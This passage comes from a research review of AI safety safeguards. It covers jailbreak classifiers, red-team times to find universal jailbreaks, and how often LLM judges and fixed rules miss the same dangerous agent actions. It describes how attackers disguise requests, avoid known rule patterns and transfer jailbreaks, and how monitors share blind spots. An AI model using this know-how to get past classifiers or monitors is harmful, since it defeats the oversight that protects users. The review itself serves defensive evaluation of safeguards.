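They also doubt the value of a guard as capable as the response model. If developers can trust such a guard, they could use it to answer the questions instead, and if they can't, the guard itself needs checking. This objection is fair when the response model may be malicious, but it is weaker for jailbreaks, where the model is usually trying to refuse and the attacker has confused it. In that case, a second copy with a different task can be useful, as the gap between judging and writing shows.

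A more capable filter doesn't always help with replies, either. Another theorem by Ball and colleagues describes harmful replies that even a filter that runs longer than the response model can't tell from safe ones. The harm is hidden in a puzzle that would take the filter or the model too long to solve, and it appears only when someone acts on the reply, so a self-check would fail too. They have in mind cases such as a complex business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee. Instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to recognize as harmful.

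These theorems all show that troublesome models can exist, but Ball and colleagues admit that the models in the proofs are contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had looked artificial. Still, the theorems don't establish how large a gap is dangerous for an ordinary model.

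Experiments suggest that the gap between classifier and response model matters, but that other factors can outweigh it. In Anthropic's tests, larger classifiers did better than smaller ones with the same training, and Wang and colleagues' small checkers failed on Bengali requests that GPT-4 could read. But the trained Haiku classifiers beat a prompted model as large as the response model. Attacks that exploit the gap can also make the response model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise requests and replies, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. They expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

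Reusing the response model's computation can narrow the gap with less compute than running a second large model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the response model's final layer as a classifier and reused the rest of the model unchanged. On fixed attacks, this classifier did slightly better than a separate one that used a quarter as much compute as the response model, while adding only an estimated 4% to the response model's compute. Probes can also use what the large model has already computed about a prompt, which an outside filter would have to compute again.

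### How long experts need

AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, measures safeguards by how long it takes to defeat them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The team could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

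Times varied widely around the average. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the team's leader said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' about five hours. Companies have concentrated on certain kinds of misuse, and requests outside those areas could take only about ten minutes. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Three months earlier, UK AISI had announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

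AISI's six hours aren't comparable to the 1,736 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The 1,736 hours are the combined time of many people, most of whom found nothing, while the six hours are the time one experienced team took to succeed. The targets also differed in developer and subject. AISI's times are for complete products, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to classifiers and how much to better safety training in the response models.

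## Judges from different developers, and fixed rules

A developer who worries that a self-check shares the response model's weaknesses can use a judge from another company, or fixed rules that involve no model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang compares both on the same set of actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a file. A checker decides whether each action may go ahead. Nobody revised the actions to get past the checkers, so the results concern ordinary errors, not attacks.

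The experiment used 1,119 actions from three collections, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. The judges were four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The rule layer had 174 rules, each of which checked the action's text for a particular pattern. The judges weren't reviewing work they had just produced, so the experiment tests whether checkers share blind spots, not whether models favor their own output.

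### Equivalent layers

If n independent checkers each miss a share g of harmful cases, together they miss gⁿ. Yang turns this around and asks how many independent checkers of the same average quality would produce the joint miss rate of a real stack:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checkers' miss rates, which for two checkers is √(p₁p₂). Two independent checkers score exactly 2.

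Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. They missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2% of the total. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about six, or 1.1%. Since ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The failure correlation φ is about 0.43.

The rules missed 13.4%. If the rules and Opus failed independently, they would both miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and they did so 1.3% of the time, or on seven actions. Here g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the score is 2.06. Adding a second judge halved the number of missed actions, while adding the rules instead cut it by almost nine-tenths, even though the rules were less accurate than the second judge.

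A completely redundant pair can score above 1. The cases both checkers miss can't outnumber those the better one misses alone, so the score can't fall below ln(smaller miss rate)/ln(g). This floor is 1 if both checkers miss 10%. If one misses 50% and the other 5%, the floor is 1.62, and the pair gets that score when the weaker checker catches nothing the better one misses. For pairs drawn from the rules and the first four judges, the floor is at most 1.17, calculated over all three collections with the stricter of two ways of counting misses.

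The score also measures only overlap. Two checkers that each miss 90% of cases still score 2 if their misses are independent.

### One developer or several

A checker could also answer "review", which refers the action to a human. This counts as a catch only if a human is there to review it, so Yang counts it both ways. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which asked for review on 47 of the dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss.

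The table also includes DeepSeek V4 Flash, a third developer's model, which judged 431 of the dangerous actions. Each cell gives the range of equivalent layers.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Review counts as a miss | Review counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 3 | 1.22–1.32 | 1.21–1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude model | 3 | 1.34–1.44 | 1.40–1.57 |
| DeepSeek and a Claude model | 3 | 1.32–1.34 | 1.31–1.43 |
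| DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Rules and any judge | 5 | 1.83–2.09 | 1.80–2.13 |

GPT-5.5 seems to complement the Claude models slightly better than they complement each other. But about half of that advantage disappears when review counts as a miss, and the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older batch with no record of the exact model version or settings. DeepSeek's verdicts have complete records, and pairs that include DeepSeek score about the same as pairs of Claude models. Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing developers where the records are reliable.

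Pairing judges from different developers may still give a small advantage. We can measure how far each pair gets from its floor towards 2, counting review as a miss. Pairs of Claude judges cover 8% to 28% of that distance, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge cover 29% to 33%. Pairing the fixed rules with any of these four judges covers 86% or more, so changing the kind of checker made far more difference than changing the developer.

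This comparison has two limits. It doesn't show how two copies of the same model would do, because the Claude judges are three different models. All the judges also worked from much the same prompt, and Ghanem lists shared prompts among the dependencies that can make two components fail together. Giving each judge a different prompt might reduce the overlap, but Yang didn't test this.

In 50 of 112 batches, the older Opus 4.8 accidentally answered in place of Opus 5, usually with no visible sign of the change. Yang repeated the test with the version of each Claude model fixed, and the pattern held. Pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37, and the rules paired with a judge scored 1.88 to 2.18. Individual miss rates were much less stable. Sonnet missed 95 dangerous actions in the main test and 21 in the repeat, mostly because the repeat used an earlier version.

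### What the rules added

Developers usually evaluate a checker by its accuracy on its own. To test whether that accuracy predicts how much the checker adds to a stack, Yang counted, for each possible group of three judges, the dangerous actions that all three missed but a further checker caught. The last column adds up the counts for the four groups, so it can include the same action more than once. A verdict of "review" counts as a miss.

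| Added checker | Missed when alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with a supplement for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rules added four times as many catches. All four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, and adding the rules reduced that to two. The cloud supplement cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but didn't improve the stack, because at least one judge in every group already caught the actions it detected. Being a different kind of checker wasn't enough either. The list of 50 patterns is as unlike a language model as the rules are, but it added little because it missed almost everything.

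If sending an action to human review counts as a catch, the rules' lead shrinks to 31 catches against 21, and 22 of the 31 come from the one group without GPT-5.5. Rules therefore have the largest advantage when no human is available to review doubtful actions.

The rules also had an advantage in the first two collections, because their developers had tuned them on the first and added rules when the second exposed gaps. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those collections, but 52.9% in the third, which covers areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud access and databases. If their misses were independent, rules that miss 52.9% and a judge that misses 10.5% would together let through 5.6%, slightly more than the 5.2% for Haiku and Opus, even though those two judges' misses overlap. The rules with one judge beat two judges in all 12 comparisons in the second collection,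 but in only one in the third.

Combining the three collections also makes the rules look more independent of the judges than they do within each collection. With review counted as a catch, the odds that one of the first four judges missed an action were 0.7 to 2.2 times as high when the rules also missed it, compared with 1.7 to 4.0 times within collections. This can happen when the collection that is hardest for the rules isn't the hardest for the judges. The corresponding figures for pairs of judges were still much higher, at 7 to 43, and the figures for the rules could be due to chance. But after correction for testing several pairs, no pairing of the rules with a judge met Yang's preset standard for independence. The experiment therefore found no reliable sign of dependence, but it didn't show that the rules and judges are independent.

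On a collection of risky command-line scripts from another team, the rules missed 77% and the three Claude judges missed 60% to 73%. Pairing the rules with a judge got a little less than halfway from complete redundancy to independence, while pairing two judges got 11% to 19% of the way.

### How much of the overlap is difficulty

Some actions are hard for any judge, so part of the overlap must come from case difficulty. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many checkers outside the pair missed it. When the score used the other two judges alone, difficulty accounted for 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how review was counted. Adding the rules to the score lowered these figures to 32% and 48%.

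Yang thinks including the fixed rules weakens the measure of difficulty, because the rules' misses show little about what is hard for judges. But a measure based only on language models counts a blind spot they all share as difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem when they measured difficulty on Vicuna alone. The data therefore can't settle how much of the overlap a better choice of judge could remove.

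### The same errors in other tasks

Studies of tasks unrelated to safety also find that language models from different developers make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two judges' errors was 0.39.

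Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. If k votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges amount to 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Effective votes aren't the same as equivalent layers, because a panel decides by majority, whereas a stack blocks whenever any checker objects.

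Sharing a model family made only a small difference. The two same-family pairs had a φ of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest φ was 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.9 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, family mattered more, and the gap in φ was 0.11.

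Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. On the sentence task, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Yang's percentages are much higher, probably because items that divide people aren't always the ones that mislead language models. Some of the shared errors may also be differences of convention. When all nine judges disagreed with the human majority, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", which suggests that the models and people have different standards for what counts as a contradiction.

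Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, the larger of two sets they took from public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This rate was only 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer, but about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Models from different developers aren't guaranteed to be different, since one pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

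The effect of accuracy is bad news for developers who want a strong checker. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so the score isn't high merely because both models are usually right. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

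The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from another family may therefore still be lenient towards a response model that makes similar mistakes.

### Checking one's own answers or another family's

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checks with checks by other models. They had 37 open models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, then had models mark the answers as correct or incorrect. The model marking an answer, called the *verifier*, could be the solver itself, another model in its family or a model from another family.

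They measured how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Let s be the share of the solver's answers that are right, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Among accepted answers, the share that are right is

precision = st / (st + (1 − s)f)

The *verifier gain* is this precision minus s. It falls as the verifier accepts more wrong answers. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. The gain is 27 percentage points if the verifier accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, but only 13 if it accepts half of them.

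Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Training models to reason step by step reduced the gain from self-checks and increased the gain from checking other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

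This is better evidence for using a model from another family than Yang's or Kohli's results, but independence isn't the only possible cause. Case difficulty may contribute, as it may to self-preference, because a strong model's own mistakes are mostly on hard problems. The gain also can't exceed the solver's error rate, so any verifier has less room to improve a strong solver's results. The study may still understate the benefit of unrelated models, because the DeepSeek models it tested are retrained Qwen models, so some pairs from different "families" share an ancestor. None of the tasks involved judging whether text was harmful.

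Ghanem proposes a measure that would isolate the overlap between a particular writer and checker. It divides the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is especially bad at catching this writer's flaws. Bayoumi and colleagues' test of models reviewing their own replies lacked the second miss rate. The ratio would be informative only if the two sets of flaws were about equally hard to detect.

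### Programs from different AI systems

Programming experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because tests settle whether a program works. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs from different models, deciding by majority, achieved only 43% or 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given. Groups whose programs all came from one model achieved less than 30%.

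Ron and colleagues, who repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs, also found that mixing coding agents helped somewhat. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Failures overlapped no more than chance would predict in 12% of pairs from the same agent and 32% of pairs from different agents. Changing the programming language had a similarly modest effect on identical failures, which occurred in 63% of pairs in the same language and 55% of pairs in different languages.

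The pair counts imply that 16 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same set of inputs, so most of them shared a single mistake despite the variety in agents, models and languages. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Ghanem points out that an error in a specification gets past every check that relies on it. Two safety judges that apply the same written policy could likewise share its gaps, even if different companies trained them.

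### When an attacker adapts

None of these comparisons use cases chosen for their ability to get past a checker. As Yang warns, an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Only the judge could then catch it. In the earlier example, the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to Opus's 10.5%, assuming the rewriting didn't change how easily Opus recognises the action.

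Rewriting an action to disguise it could make it more suspicious to a judge. In Yang's data, two judges were less likely to miss an action together if it contained an encoded or indirect command. But this result rests on at most three joint misses for each pair, and nobody had optimized the disguises. Fixed rules also have an advantage over any language model because an attacker can't override them with persuasive text, though an attacker can still avoid their patterns. Having to avoid those patterns and mislead a judge at the same time makes the attack harder, provided that the rules cover that kind of action.

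A judge from another model family can make attacks harder to prepare, because an attacker who has practiced only on the response model doesn't know how the judge will respond. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that attacks transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations, although some strong attacks also transfer between dissimilar ones. Developers should therefore test how similar the two models are, instead of assuming that models from different companies are dissimilar.

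Using a judge from another model family can't be expected to remove errors that come from shared training text, or to help much with a request that looks harmless to any capable reader. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can target the whole system. Such attacks succeeded against a Qwen model guarded by Gemma classifiers. A capable judge that resembles the response model may be safer than a weak one from another company, because the weak judge's extra misses can easily outweigh the small reduction in shared errors.
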